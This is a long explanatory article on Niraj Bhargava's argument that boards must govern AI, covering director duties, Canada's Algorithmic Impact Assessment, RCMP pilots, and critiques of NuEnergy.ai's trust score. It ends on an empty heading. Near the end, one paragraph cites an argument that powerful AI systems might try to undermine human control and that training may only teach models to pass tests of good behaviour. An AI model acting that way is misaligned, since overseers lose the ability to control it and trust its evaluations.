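# Niraj Bhargava's case for AI governance frameworks in boards and organisations

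## Who Niraj Bhargava is and why he says boards must govern AI, 2018 to 2020

Niraj Bhargava is a Canadian engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded and runs NuEnergy.ai, an Ottawa company that sells advice, training and software for governing artificial intelligence (AI). AI governance covers the rules and checks an organisation uses to decide which AI systems to use, who is responsible for them and when to switch one off. Since about 2018, Bhargava has urged companies, police forces and government departments to write those rules before they use AI, and to measure whether each system deserves trust. He also holds that the board of directors, or the governing body of an organisation without a board, is responsible for AI governance.

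Niraj Bhargava ran home-energy companies before he worked on AI. He studied systems design engineering at the University of Waterloo and later took an MBA at Ivey Business School, according to *Niraj Bhargava*, a profile by The Royal, the Ottawa mental-health hospital on whose board he sat. Early in his career he worked as an engineer at Bell-Northern Research and in marketing at General Electric. He then led Enerstat, the first company to sell electronic programmable thermostats, through a turnaround and an acquisition. According to Carleton University's *Niraj Bhargava*, he joined the business school at Queen's University in 1998 and was dean of business at Royal Roads University from 2004 to 2006. He also co-founded Energate, a home-energy company that raised over $15 million while he led it. He has completed a training programme for directors and chaired the innovation committee of the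 hospital's board.

In 2017 Bhargava was chief executive of Fluent.ai, a start-up whose AI software recognises spoken commands and his last company before NuEnergy.ai. He told the Ottawa Business Journal that "just about all technology can be voice-enabled". The interview, *Artificial intelligence startup Fluent.ai secures $1.8M in seed funding*, contains nothing about bias or oversight. About a year later his business was checking other people's AI. In 2024 he told Communitech, a technology hub in Waterloo, that NuEnergy.ai's founders had "made a deliberate choice" to work on governance and trust and leave the algorithms to others.

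Sources disagree on when NuEnergy.ai was founded. VentureBeat gives 2017, while the company's own *NuEnergy.ai partners with York Regional Police on AI governance and education project* gives 2018. An Invest Ottawa job listing gives 2015, which may refer to The New Energy Group, an advisory firm Bhargava ran earlier. *Ottawa developers espouse the responsibility and business case for ethical artificial intelligence*, an Ottawa Business Journal article from early 2019, described the firm as "roughly a year into business", which best fits 2018.

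### What a governance framework contains

A bank might use software to help it decide loan applications. The software, usually called a model, finds patterns in the bank's records of who repaid past loans and gives each new applicant a score. An AI governance framework is the bank's set of written rules for the model. The rules specify who may approve the model, what data it may use, which tests it must pass before launch and at intervals afterwards, which applications a person must review, and which manager can shut it off.

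Solway and Flynn (2026), lawyers who advise boards, recommend something similar in *Stop Hallucinating*, a checklist from the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones. It calls for a register of every AI system with a named owner, a ranking of uses by risk, and plans for testing a system and rolling it back if it fails. Bhargava told IT Business that his own version has three stages. NuEnergy.ai first finds out what the client does and how far along its AI projects are. It then writes a framework with the client, because a bank and a technology company need different questions, and afterwards it monitors the systems.

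The terms *bias*, *transparency* and *drift* recur in his interviews. Bias means that the model treats some group worse without good reason. If loan officers once turned away sound applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the records reflect those decisions and the loan model will probably reproduce them. Transparency means that the bank can find out how the model was built, on what data, and why it scored an applicant as it did. Drift means that the model's performance changes after launch, usually because conditions change while the model stays the same. For example, interest rates rise, and borrowers who would have coped in the years covered by the model's data now default. Communitech's *Managing AI risk* defines drift as the potential for a program "to evolve away from its original directives over time", though this wording suggests software that rewrites itself. Because conditions change,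 passing a test at launch is poor evidence of how the model will perform two years later, which is the practical reason for including monitoring in the framework.

### The argument of 2019 and 2020

Bhargava first made the case publicly on 1 March 2019, in a NuEnergy.ai sales announcement titled *NuEnergy launches revolutionary methodology to build Trust across AI applications* (2019). The company had qualified for the Canadian government's AI Source List, a roster of companies that may bid for federal AI work, and used the announcement to promote its Machine Trust Index, a method of scoring how much trust an AI system deserves. Bhargava observed that governments and businesses already have "many checks and balances for human trust" and argued that machines now need their own. He also said, "If you can't measure AI, you can't manage AI," a line he has repeated ever since.

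That spring, he told the Ottawa Business Journal why AI should be treated differently from older software. Machine learning has a "self-learning capability", he said, which creates its benefit but also means "we need to think differently about how we would manage it". In May 2019 he gave a free public talk on the subject at Carleton University, advertised in IEEE Ottawa's *Managing the development of AI and Machines that learn* (2019).

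Bhargava brought boards into his argument in October 2020, in *NuEnergy.ai leads on the Governance of AI*, an interview with the Canadian electronics magazine EP&T Magazine. Asked who should develop an AI governance policy and who is accountable, he said every organisation has an accountable governing body, often the board, which may assign the task to senior management. He added that legislation tends to lag behind technology, and that because AI can influence decisions and keep learning, governing bodies "need to not only govern people, but also machines".

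Together, these statements form one argument. Organisations use supervisors, auditors and spending limits to check the people who act for them. AI systems now shape decisions that those people used to make alone, and a system's performance can change after it is put into use. Lawmakers have not caught up, so an organisation that waits for a statute will run its AI without checks until one passes. An organisation already has a body responsible for what it does, and in a company that is the board. Directors can delegate the daily work but must still oversee it, so they need someone to measure the AI and report the results to them.

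Bhargava has since changed his wording but hardly his argument. When NuEnergy.ai launched its software with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), he explained that the company also taught boards of directors, because governing "their machines and algorithms" is "a fiduciary responsibility of corporations". The remark appears in IT Business' *Canadian firm, RCMP team to develop AI governance framework*. A month later, he said in Ottawa Business Journal's *Techopia Live* that the conversation in the private sector is often about reputation, media attention and the prospect of legislation. He later told IT World Canada that boards should build on what they already do about cyber risk, and that it is a mistake to wait for formal regulation. In 2023 he told VentureBeat that "governance belongs at the board level". By 2024 he had broadened the claim, telling Communitech that "every organization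 should have a policy and framework on how AI is used".

Most of Bhargava's argument is hard to dispute, but his point that the law lags behind AI needs qualifying, because general law applies to AI even without an AI statute. Solway and Flynn cite Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had described wrongly. On balance, this strengthens Bhargava's case, since a company that can already be liable for its software has more reason to check it.

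The slogan about measurement is weaker. Boards manage many things that nobody can measure, such as the choice of the next chief executive. With the loan model, the bank can and should count refusals by age or sex and compare predicted defaults with real ones. Measurement can also help the bank judge whether it is fair to let an applicant's postal code affect the score, but it cannot settle that question. The slogan also gives boards a reason to buy a product that Bhargava sells. That does not make it false, but the case for board oversight would stand without the slogan.

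### What the law asks of directors

The phrase "fiduciary responsibility" is imprecise as a statement of Canadian law. Section 122 of the *Canada Business Corporations Act* (1985), which governs federally incorporated companies, requires each director and officer to act honestly and in good faith for the corporation's benefit, and to use the "care, diligence and skill" of a reasonably prudent person in a similar situation. In *Peoples Department Stores v. Wise* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada called the duty of good faith the fiduciary duty, or duty of loyalty, and held that the duty of care is distinct from it. A director who takes a bribe from an AI vendor is disloyal, but Bhargava is talking about carelessness, which may include never asking what the loan model does.

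The *Peoples* case shows how much room the duty of care leaves directors. Three brothers were the only directors of Peoples, a retail chain that their company, Wise, had bought. In 1994 they adopted a joint purchasing policy under which Peoples bought goods for both chains and in effect lent Wise large sums. By June, Peoples' financial statements showed that Wise owed it more than $18 million, mostly from a transfer of stock that the companies later cancelled. Both companies went bankrupt in January 1995. The trustee in bankruptcy sued the brothers, and the trial judge awarded $4.44 million against them. The Quebec Court of Appeal reversed the award, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal, finding that the brothers had breached neither duty.

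The directors had never formally put the inventory policy in writing or passed a board resolution to approve it. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because all three directors knew about the policy, while an organisation may use an AI system that no director has heard of. But the directors still won the leading Canadian case on the duty of care, so it would be difficult to argue from it that a board breaks the law merely by lacking an AI governance framework.

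The court did require a sensible process. Directors meet the standard if they act "prudently and on a reasonably informed basis". Langlois' *Duties and Obligations of Directors* quotes this passage and describes it as imposing a duty of means, not of results. Judges will not use hindsight to second-guess a reasonable business decision, and "perfection is not demanded", as Mondaq's *Peoples Department Stores Inc. v. Wise* reports. The bank's directors would therefore be in a good position even if the loan model later failed, provided they had asked how management tested it and had reasonable grounds to accept the answer. Directors who approved the model without asking anything would have a harder time claiming that they were reasonably informed.

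American law treats the question as one of oversight. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the governing standard is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 decision about a health-care company. Boards have considerable latitude under this standard, but they must set up a system of oversight, monitor it and act on red flags (Fortune, 2024). Bafus, Bell and Grasso apply the standard to AI in *AI in the Boardroom*, a guide from the US law firm Fenwick. They advise that directors have fiduciary duties to implement and monitor AI governance systems, particularly where AI is a "mission-critical" risk, meaning one on which the business depends. Bhargava's vocabulary is thus closer to American usage than to the Canadian court's.

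Directors face personal liability under *Caremark* for sustained or systematic failure rather than a single bad decision. A lender's directors would be at risk if they had no way of learning how its loan model performed, or if they received repeated reports of discrimination and did nothing. They would be at much less risk if they had a modest reporting system and used it, even if a better system existed. On these accounts, neither Delaware nor Canadian law requires a board to buy a trust score or adopt any particular framework.

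So the law supports Bhargava's premise that AI falls within duties directors already have, but gives less support to his claim that every organisation needs a framework. Slaw's *What the Minutes Show*, a Canadian governance column from July 2026, calls the existing duties "more than adequate as a starting point" and asks for oversight in proportion to the harm a system could do. By that standard, a board should pay attention to software that screens job applicants but hardly needs to consider software that formats documents. Bhargava's legal language also doesn't fit his customers well. At the time of the RCMP launch he described the federal government as his primary market, and a government department has no directors under the corporations statute. For public bodies, his argument has to rest on public trust and the rules that government sets for itself.

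### Directors who are not experts

Many directors know they could not tell a good loan model from a bad one. Miriam Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, reports in Partnership on AI's *5 Questions with EqualAI's President & CEO Miriam Vogel* that boards "generally feel unprepared for their oversight role". If so, boards put in charge of AI may approve it with little scrutiny. Solway and Flynn take this concern seriously and put expertise first on their list, saying that a board should recruit directors who understand AI or retain outside advisers who do.

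Bhargava's answer is to teach directors and simplify the information they receive. NuEnergy.ai runs courses for boards, and by the time of the 2020 interview it had taught more than 50 senior leaders at Transport Canada, the federal transport department. Its software presents results on dashboards, and he told VentureBeat that the trust score is meant to "communicate to non technical people what they need to know". In an account of a webinar on boards, Ivey Business School's *Governance lessons for boards in a polycrisis era* (2026) similarly describes education as "becoming part of the fiduciary role itself".

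The law gives directors some reason to accept the offer. Older English cases judged directors by their own knowledge and abilities, so less was expected of an ignorant director. The Canadian statute replaced that test with the standard of a reasonably prudent person, so ignorance of AI is a poor excuse. Directors who learn about AI are not held to a higher standard either. Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada Confirms Directors' Fiduciary Duties* reads the *Peoples* judgment as holding directors with special expertise to the same standard as their colleagues.

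Simple measures are the more doubtful half of his answer. A single figure is easy to read but hard to question, and a director who doesn't know what went into it is trusting the people who scored the AI system instead of the system itself. The Slaw columnist wants directors to know enough to notice when an answer is "reassuring in tone but empty in substance", and they need the same knowledge to judge a dashboard. The column proposes asking whether the organisation uses AI, who uses it and with what information, who owns the risk, and whether staff follow the policy. A board can ask these questions at its next meeting without a score or new software.

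## Guardrails before deployment: the Canadian government pilots, 2021 to 2023

Bhargava argues that an organisation should put guardrails around an AI system before using it. *Guardrails* is his usual word for limits, checks and measurements. "You don't build a superhighway and then wait for that first accident" before thinking about guardrails, he told Ottawa Business Journal. He credited the lesson to Transport Canada, one of his company's first customers.

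The comparison is sound about timing, but road engineers have decades of crash records showing where vehicles leave the road, and crash tests showing which barriers will stop them. An organisation that puts AI to a new use may have no record of failures, so its first guardrails will partly be guesses. It has more evidence when AI takes over an existing task. The bank, for instance, can test its loan model on thousands of past applications before using it on a live one.

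Bhargava concedes part of this. He told IT Business that guardrails "may not be perfect to stop every accident" and must keep evolving, but that enough is known to start. That is reasonable, but it depends heavily on what happens after launch. If the first guardrails are guesses, the organisation has to record its errors and near misses to learn where the guardrails should have been.

### The four steps

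NuEnergy.ai first teaches a client's executives what questions AI raises. The company and the client then write a framework based on the client's values, its compliance requirements and, most importantly in Bhargava's view, what the client's customers or other stakeholders regard as trustworthy. Next, NuEnergy.ai configures its software, the Machine Trust Platform, to match the framework, and monitoring follows.

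It makes sense to put the software third, because a test for bias is useless until someone has decided which groups to compare and how large a gap to tolerate, and the people who run the organisation should make those decisions. The drawback is that a client helps write the standard it will use to judge itself.

Bhargava told Communitech that the questions also depend on how far a project has got. Suppose a federal department wants a model to recommend who should receive a disability benefit. While preparing the data, staff need to know whether the department may lawfully use the old case files and whether some kinds of disability hardly appear in them. Once they have a model, they can compare its errors across groups and check whether an officer can find out why it recommended a refusal. Before launch, someone has to decide who may overrule the model and how an applicant can appeal. After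 launch, the department has to watch for drift, since the eligibility rules may change and recommendations learned from old files may then be wrong.

Some of Bhargava's clients came to him after their models were "already out there and drifting". It was too late for them to follow the advice to act first, so the work began with monitoring.

The software was also less complete in 2021 than the method suggests. Clients could fill in self-assessment scorecards, rate a system against an index and build dashboards, and 20 Canadian organisations were using some part of the platform. But Bhargava told IT Business that applying some of the tools to a particular dataset or model still required custom work. Clients could therefore buy self-assessment tools more easily than a direct test of their models.

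### The Algorithmic Impact Assessment

NuEnergy.ai built the Canadian government's existing pre-deployment check, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, into the platform. The assessment is a questionnaire that rates the risk of an automated decision system. Federal departments have had to use it since April 2019, when the Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024).

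The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the senior official in charge of the programme, usually an assistant deputy minister, to complete the assessment and publish the result before the system goes into production. The directive covers systems that make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Systems in test environments are exempt.

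The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps a department has taken to reduce that risk. Officials answer them at the start of the design phase and again before launch. They must also review the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The table shows the six risk areas, with invented scores for the disability-benefit model.

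| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Hypothetical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project: reasons for automating, people served | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System: capabilities, who built it | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm: whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision: type of decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact: effects on rights, health, income; whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 | 29 |
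| Data: personal information, accuracy, bias | 16 | 55 | 26 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 92 |

A score of 92 out of 169 is 54%. Scores up to 25% put a system at Level I, 26% to 50% at Level II, 51% to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. The benefit model is therefore at Level III, or high impact, unless the mitigation answers change the result.

Those answers are worth up to 77 points, for measures such as consulting the people affected, testing the data for bias and keeping an audit trail. A department that earns at least 80% of the points may deduct 15% from its risk score. With 61 points, or 79%, the department doesn't qualify and the model stays at Level III. One more point would allow the deduction, lowering the risk score from 92 to 78.2, which is 46% of the maximum and puts the model at Level II.

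That single point greatly changes the requirements. Under the directive as it stood in early 2024, a Level III system needed the approval of the deputy head, the department's most senior official. Staff had to take training courses, and a person had to make the final decision on each application. A Level II system could decide without direct human involvement and needed no special approval, but the department still had to get a review from at least one outside expert or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Level I required no peer review, while Level IV required at least two experts and the approval of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. The Secretariat has since amended the directive, but its *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* keeps peer review for Levels II to IV.

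It makes sense to reward a department for its safeguards, but an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses loses the same benefit at either level. More strangely, the instructions tell officials to choose the option with the lowest score when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it makes an unfamiliar system look safer than it may be. A department knows least about a new use of AI, which was also the difficulty with the highway comparison, and here its ignorance can lower the score.

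The assessment also depends on departments completing and publishing it. Ricochet Media's *Inside the black box reshaping Canada's benefits system*, which refers to events as late as November 2025, counted only 30 published assessments. Renée Sieber of McGill University and the doctoral candidate Ana Brandusescu reviewed the assessments for a 2025 study and found that almost every department refused to release them. Even so, the questionnaire is a practical example of what Bhargava recommends. It requires a named official to consider harm before launch, and anyone can reuse it for free.

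### Clearview AI and the RCMP pilot

The RCMP had its first problem with AI before it tested NuEnergy.ai's software. It had used facial recognition from Clearview AI, a US company that had copied more than three billion images from websites without the consent of the people in them. Customers could submit a photograph of a stranger and search for matching faces. The RCMP bought two licences in October 2019, and officers also used free trial accounts.

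The RCMP at first told the federal privacy commissioner's office, wrongly, that it was not using Clearview. It publicly acknowledged the use in February 2020 and stopped that July, when the company left Canada, according to the RCMP's *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021). The commissioner, Daniel Therrien, published his findings in June 2021 in *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward*. Clearview's records showed that the RCMP had run hundreds of searches through at least 19 accounts. The force had said it used the service mainly to find and rescue children who were victims of online sexual abuse, but it could not satisfactorily account for the vast majority of the searches.

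Therrien concluded that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act because a federal institution may not collect personal information from a company that gathered it unlawfully. The RCMP disagreed, arguing that it would be unreasonable to hold the force responsible for a supplier's compliance with the law. But it accepted his recommendation to set up, within 12 months, a system to track and assess new ways of collecting personal information. It had already started a unit for this, the National Technology Onboarding Program.

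The case supports Bhargava's argument for acting early. Someone who asked before the first search where Clearview got its pictures would have found the problem without needing software. But the RCMP denied that it had a duty to ask, and a framework based on its own view of its legal duties might have left the question out. This is the risk of letting clients define responsible AI for themselves. The trial accounts pose another problem because a governance platform can only assess the tools that people enter into it. According to CFJC Today's *Canadian police partner with AI in arms race against criminals* (2025), Toronto police had the same problem and admitted in 2021 that officers had used Clearview without telling their chief.

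NuEnergy.ai and the RCMP announced their pilot in the second half of 2021. It was part of Innovative Solutions Canada, a federal programme through which departments act as first customers for Canadian inventions. The RCMP was the first department approved to test the company's platform. After a course for executives, the company and the force were to develop a framework for responsible AI and test the initial software.

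In December 2022 the RCMP awarded a contract for a second year, with the more specific aim of testing whether the platform could help police assess AI-based technologies thoroughly and quickly. Paul Boudreau, the RCMP's executive director of technical operations, said the force wanted to learn more about how the platform might support the onboarding program.

During the first year of the pilot, the onboarding program lacked full funding and an established framework, and units did not have to use it, according to the RCMP's *Audit of Emerging Investigative Technologies* (2023). The internal auditors, who worked from November 2021 to October 2022, examined drones, a DNA-based genealogy technique and a data project, but left out facial recognition because of legal proceedings. They found no force-wide process for assessing, adopting and monitoring new investigative technology. In general, units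 bought what they needed locally, and the force treated cost as its measure of risk. Investigators paid for genealogy searches on purchasing cards because the initial price was well under $10,000, although nobody had assessed how the foreign laboratories protected the DNA data.

The auditors were judging the force's procedures rather than NuEnergy.ai, but their findings show how little a platform could achieve on its own. In May 2022 the RCMP commissioner told commanding officers that anyone considering new operational technology had to consult the program. That order probably did more to prevent another case like Clearview than any dashboard could, because it let the reviewers see a tool before officers used it.

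### The industry and procurement departments

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, tested the platform next. The Government of Canada's *Contract Details* records a contract worth $610,110.14, running from 4 February to 30 November 2022, with NewEnergy Community Inc., which operates as NuEnergy.ai. The department awarded it without competition, on the ground that only one supplier could do the work. The entry describes the purchase as software licence and maintenance fees and does not identify any AI system the department meant to assess.

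The third project had a clearer purpose, which was to write a framework for buying AI responsibly. It was for Public Services and Procurement Canada, which buys goods and services, including AI, for the rest of the government. NuEnergy.ai announced the work on 18 August 2022 in *Government of Canada applies AI Governance to mitigate risks in Procurement* (2022). The company taught executives and held workshops, which included people from other departments, to write the framework. The department could then apply the guardrails to AI purchases that it supported across the government.

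Bhargava gave Communitech a good reason to start with purchasing. AI "can be embedded in a lot of other procurements", he said, so a buyer may not know that a product contains it. A department might order case management software that includes a model for ranking cases by urgency. If the purchasing form asks every supplier about AI, the department learns of the model before it signs. This approach would also miss a case like Clearview, because an officer who opens a free trial account never fills in a purchasing form.

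### What passing the federal test shows

The three departments were testing a product still in development. The Testing Stream of Innovative Solutions Canada exists to "procure, test and evaluate" prototypes that are nearly ready for sale, according to the University of Guelph's *Testing Stream*. A company that completes its first contract may apply for the Pathway to Commercialization, a list from which departments can buy directly. According to helloDarwin's *Enhancing capabilities in complex environments*, a summary of a more recent call, companies have 12 months to apply, and products can stay on the list for up to three years.

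NuEnergy.ai joined the list in 2023. Federal departments and Crown corporations (state-owned companies) could then buy its platform directly for three years, according to IT World Canada's *AI governance firm meets criteria to sell its services*. Bhargava called it "a big win", and it was one for a small company, because selling to a government for the first time is slow and expensive.

The approval is evidence that NuEnergy.ai could carry out a federal contract and meet the entry criteria for the list, but not that its platform can tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one. A department could test this by having the platform and independent experts assess the same AI tools, without access to each other's conclusions, and comparing the results. It could also follow the tools for a year or two to see whether those with good assessments caused fewer errors and complaints.

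Neither Innovative Solutions Canada nor the RCMP appears to have published results from the pilots. Ricochet Media, which obtained government documents through access-to-information requests, reported that federal bodies paid more than $2.4 million to pilot the software between 2019 and 2022. Ricochet found no public information on what the platform had achieved or whether it worked as advertised. The RCMP's *Transparency Blueprint*, released in September 2024, lists ten principles for judging technology and gives a total of 28 completed assessments. The RCMP promises to publish summaries of some of them later.

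Bhargava has nevertheless used the federal tests as a credential. According to Ricochet Media, he told the York Regional Police Board in November 2025 that the company had "graduated out of a testing program", and his slides called the software "Government of Canada approved". "Approved" is accurate about purchasing, but a police board could easily think it meant the government had found that the software works.

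There are no published results, so the best available evidence is what customers did next, which is mixed. The RCMP signed up for a second year, and the federal benefits department bought a licence in 2024. The industry department used the platform for most of 2022 but did not agree to a new contract when Bhargava proposed one in April 2023.

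## A trust score and a claim to independence, 2023 to 2024

On 5 September 2023 the US patent office granted NuEnergy.ai a patent on its Machine Trust Index, the score Bhargava had promoted since 2019. The patent, *Methods and systems for the measurement of relative trustworthiness* (Bhargava, Speckeen, Steeg and colleagues, 2023), is the fullest public account of how the company turns principles such as fairness and privacy into a number. Patent examiners check that an invention is new and not obvious, but not whether systems with high scores deserve trust. The software on sale also need not include everything the patent describes.

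### From principles to a number

The score starts with a pool of criteria. Some are questions that people answer, such as who collected the data the model learned from and who has access to it. Software computes others, such as the share of predictions that are correct. In *NuEnergy.ai secures patent for its Machine Trust Index* (2023), the company lists privacy, ethics, transparency and bias as the essential things to measure. Bhargava told EP&T Magazine that clients develop the "ethical and trust questions" themselves. The weight of each criterion also varies by client. In the inventors' example, a medical client would put more weight on securing its data than a client with no privacy concerns.

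The software can combine the answers in a weighted sum. The inventors write a system's predicted trustworthiness as F(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …), where each *a* is a sub-score, each *w* is its weight, and the function F keeps the result between 0 and 1. The software then compares this prediction with the system's "actual trustworthiness", which it derives from user feedback and reported outcomes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference across all the systems it has scored.

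That step has a serious weakness. The users of a loan model are the bank's staff, not the applicants, and the staff may be happy with the model even when it wrongly refuses people. The bank never learns that those people would have repaid. Unless someone looks for such cases, the weights will come to predict what satisfies the staff.

The inventors also propose principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. Applied to the results for 50 loan models, it would give more weight to the criteria on which the models differ. This helps to tell the models apart, but if all 50 protected privacy equally badly, privacy would not affect their ranking. The inventors similarly call a question useless if it always gets the same answer. That is true for ranking, but even if every client so far has been able to switch its system off, a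 board still needs to know about the first client that cannot.

The software uses the score to place the system in a red, yellow or green zone. Bhargava told Communitech that his company works out with each client what is acceptable. For a system in the red zone it recommends a remedy, such as more training data to correct a bias. The company repeats the measurement to catch drift, so a fall from 78 to 64 over a year would prompt someone to find out what had changed.

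A change in a model's trust score might come from the scoring method. According to the inventors, the index is for comparing systems that do the same job, or one system's earlier and later scores, and comparisons between systems work only if the criteria and weights are the same or comparable. A method that keeps adjusting its own weights can break that condition. Before a board concludes that a model has drifted, it should ask for the earlier and later scores calculated with the same weights.

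NuEnergy.ai's announcements about the index include no client scores, no boundaries for the coloured zones and no study of whether high-scoring systems cause less harm. An outsider can therefore follow the general method but cannot reproduce a result.

### Testing a model from outside

Many clients buy AI from suppliers who will not reveal how it works. Bhargava told VentureBeat that his company spends as much time on methods for these "black boxes" as on models it can inspect. When it cannot get the training data, it generates test data, feeds that to the model and studies the output.

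The patent describes a bias test of this kind. The client names the sensitive variables, such as sex or age. The software measures how strongly age influences the loan model's results, then shuffles the ages at random among the applicants and measures again. The shuffled ages are unrelated to the applicants, so any remaining influence is noise. The difference between the two measurements gives the bias index. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how much of that difference could be due to chance.

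The result depends heavily on how the tester measures influence. If the tester changes an input and watches the output, a model that never receives an applicant's race will pass, even if it relies on postal codes that closely track race. Correlating race with the model's decisions would reveal a racial gap in those decisions, but not whether the bank had a good reason for it. The inventors list both kinds of technique.

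A rival product, Certifai, offered an "AI Trust Index" in 2019 that also worked without access to the model's internals. AIwire (2019) reported that its software ran slightly altered versions of a client's data through the model hundreds of thousands of times to find the point at which the model treated people differently. For the loan model, this could mean submitting two applicants with the same income and debts but different ages, so that any difference in their scores could not come from their finances.

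Testing a model from outside is a sensible response to secretive suppliers, but invented applicants cannot show whether its predictions come true, because nobody lends them money. The patent's test of accuracy retrains the model on part of its data and has it predict the rest. The tester does not need to see how the model works, but does need permission to retrain it, which the seller of a finished product may refuse. Some faults also do not appear in outputs. Testing the accuracy of Clearview AI's matches, for example, would not have shown the RCMP how the company had obtained its photographs.

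### How an average can hide a failure

This example uses invented scores and an illustrative calculation, not NuEnergy.ai's formula. Suppose a loan model does well on privacy, transparency and ethics but scores 36 for bias because it treats older applicants badly. Higher scores are better, so 36 means a lot of bias. A total of 70 or more is green, 50 to 69.9 is yellow, and anything lower is red.

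| Dimension | Sub-score | Equal weights | More weight on bias | Less weight on bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 92 | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| Transparency | 84 | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| Ethics | 88 | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| Bias | 36 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Total | | 75.0 | 67.2 | 82.8 |
| Zone | | Green | Yellow | Green |
| Zone if any sub-score below 50 means red | | Red | Red | Red |

With equal weights, the model is rated green. Raising the weight on bias to 40% moves it to yellow, while cutting that weight to 10% makes the model look better, although the model itself hasn't changed. Weights alone would put it in the red zone only if bias counted for more than 73% of the total, whereas setting a minimum score for each dimension puts it there immediately.

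The average also lets a client offset one fault with unrelated improvements. If clearer documentation raises the bank's transparency score by 12 points, its bias score can fall from 36 to 24 under equal weights without changing the total, even though the documentation does nothing for the older applicants the model refuses.

*The FRIES Trust Score*, a research proposal from the Lamarr Institute, covers fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety, and contains a partial safeguard. An assessor rates each risk from 0 to 10 on its likelihood, severity and chance of detection, with 10 the most trustworthy. The method multiplies the three ratings and takes the cube root, which penalises a low rating more than an ordinary average would. It then weights and combines the results. A zero for a particularly serious risk reduces the whole score to zero.

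The institute's example, a model that selects job applicants, scores 6.24 out of 10. Its sub-scores range from about 5.2 for robustness to 7.1 for fairness, so the total is a fair summary. But the override applies only to a score of zero, so a system would still get a respectable total if an assessor gave a serious risk a 1. The institute also acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

### Whether one number is enough

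Bhargava argues for a single score because non-specialists have to use it. Directors may meet for only a few hours each quarter and will not read ten test reports on every system. If a score has dropped into the red zone, they at least know which system to ask about.

Still, people can reasonably make different decisions about two programs with the same score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, gave the example of a program that picks music and one that helps to diagnose cancer. The two might score the same on all nine factors NIST had proposed for user trust, yet people would reasonably trust them differently because a mistake about cancer does more harm. Bhargava can answer this objection, since he adapts the index to each client and can require a higher score for the cancer program. But a board that sees a score of 75 for both programs needs to know that the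 required scores differ.

Carol Smith of Carnegie Mellon University argues in *Letting Go of the Numbers* that an AI system's trustworthiness can be measured, but not by statistics alone. Smith also wants evidence from the people who use the system and those it affects, because an accuracy figure is a poor guide to whether it suits their needs. The aim is "calibrated trust", or confidence that matches what the system can do. Without it, a benefits officer who sees a green light may trust the model with cases unlike any the testers tried. NuEnergy.ai's index is not purely statistical, since part of it comes from questionnaires, but converting the answers into points discards the explanations that Smith wants people to read.

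A score can also influence people who never see how it was made. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) proposes that people judge a system from cues, that how accurately they judge it depends partly on how relevant the cues are, and that one person's assessment affects the next person's. If a department trusts a green light and a police board then trusts the department, the board has no more evidence than the department had.

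For the newest AI systems, the measurements are also in doubt. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. A board that receives a trust score for a general-purpose AI agent cannot check it against outcomes the way a bank can eventually check its loan model's predictions against actual defaults.

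A board can therefore use a low or falling score to decide where to look, but it should not approve a system based on a high score without seeing the sub-scores and the minimum for each. Including these would add four lines to a dashboard, and directors could still read it.

### Who sets the pass mark

The client that chooses the questions and agrees the thresholds usually wants its system to pass. A bank might ask for tests by sex and age but not by disability, or lower the green boundary after seeing a disappointing result. This can happen without bad faith, because a manager who has spent two years on a project will find it easy to believe that the dimension on which it scores worst is the least important.

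A client can reduce the problem by fixing the weights and thresholds before testing begins, and by recording the reason for any later change. Some questions should be mandatory. Canadian human rights law already prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, so a framework could require a test for each ground relevant to the system. Applicants, or groups that represent them, could also help set the minimums, in keeping with Bhargava's emphasis on stakeholders.

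### The independence argument

Bhargava proposes third-party assessment as a check on companies' self-interest. Many companies say they understand responsible AI, he told VentureBeat, but "they're governing their own AI and marketing their own AI", and so have their own biases. He made the same point to Communitech by citing former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, who had said AI companies should not "mark their own homework". Bhargava presents NuEnergy.ai, which does not sell the AI models it assesses, as an impartial evaluator.

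He is right about the developers. A company that has spent heavily on a model loses money if a test delays the launch, and its staff may overlook the same flaws as the people who built it. An assessor with no model to sell avoids both problems.

Even if NuEnergy.ai is independent of the developer, it is not independent of the client, who pays it to provide training, help write the framework, supply the software and assess the AI. If the assessment finds that the guardrails are poor, the company may be criticising its own work, and a client who dislikes the result can decline to renew.

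How much this matters depends on why the client wants the assessment. Bhargava's claim to independence is strong when a department is buying AI from an outside supplier, because the department wants to hear about defects before it pays, and its interests largely coincide with an honest assessor's. The claim is weak when a police force wants to reassure the public about a tool it already uses, since the force has less reason to welcome bad news.

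### What two clients bought in 2024

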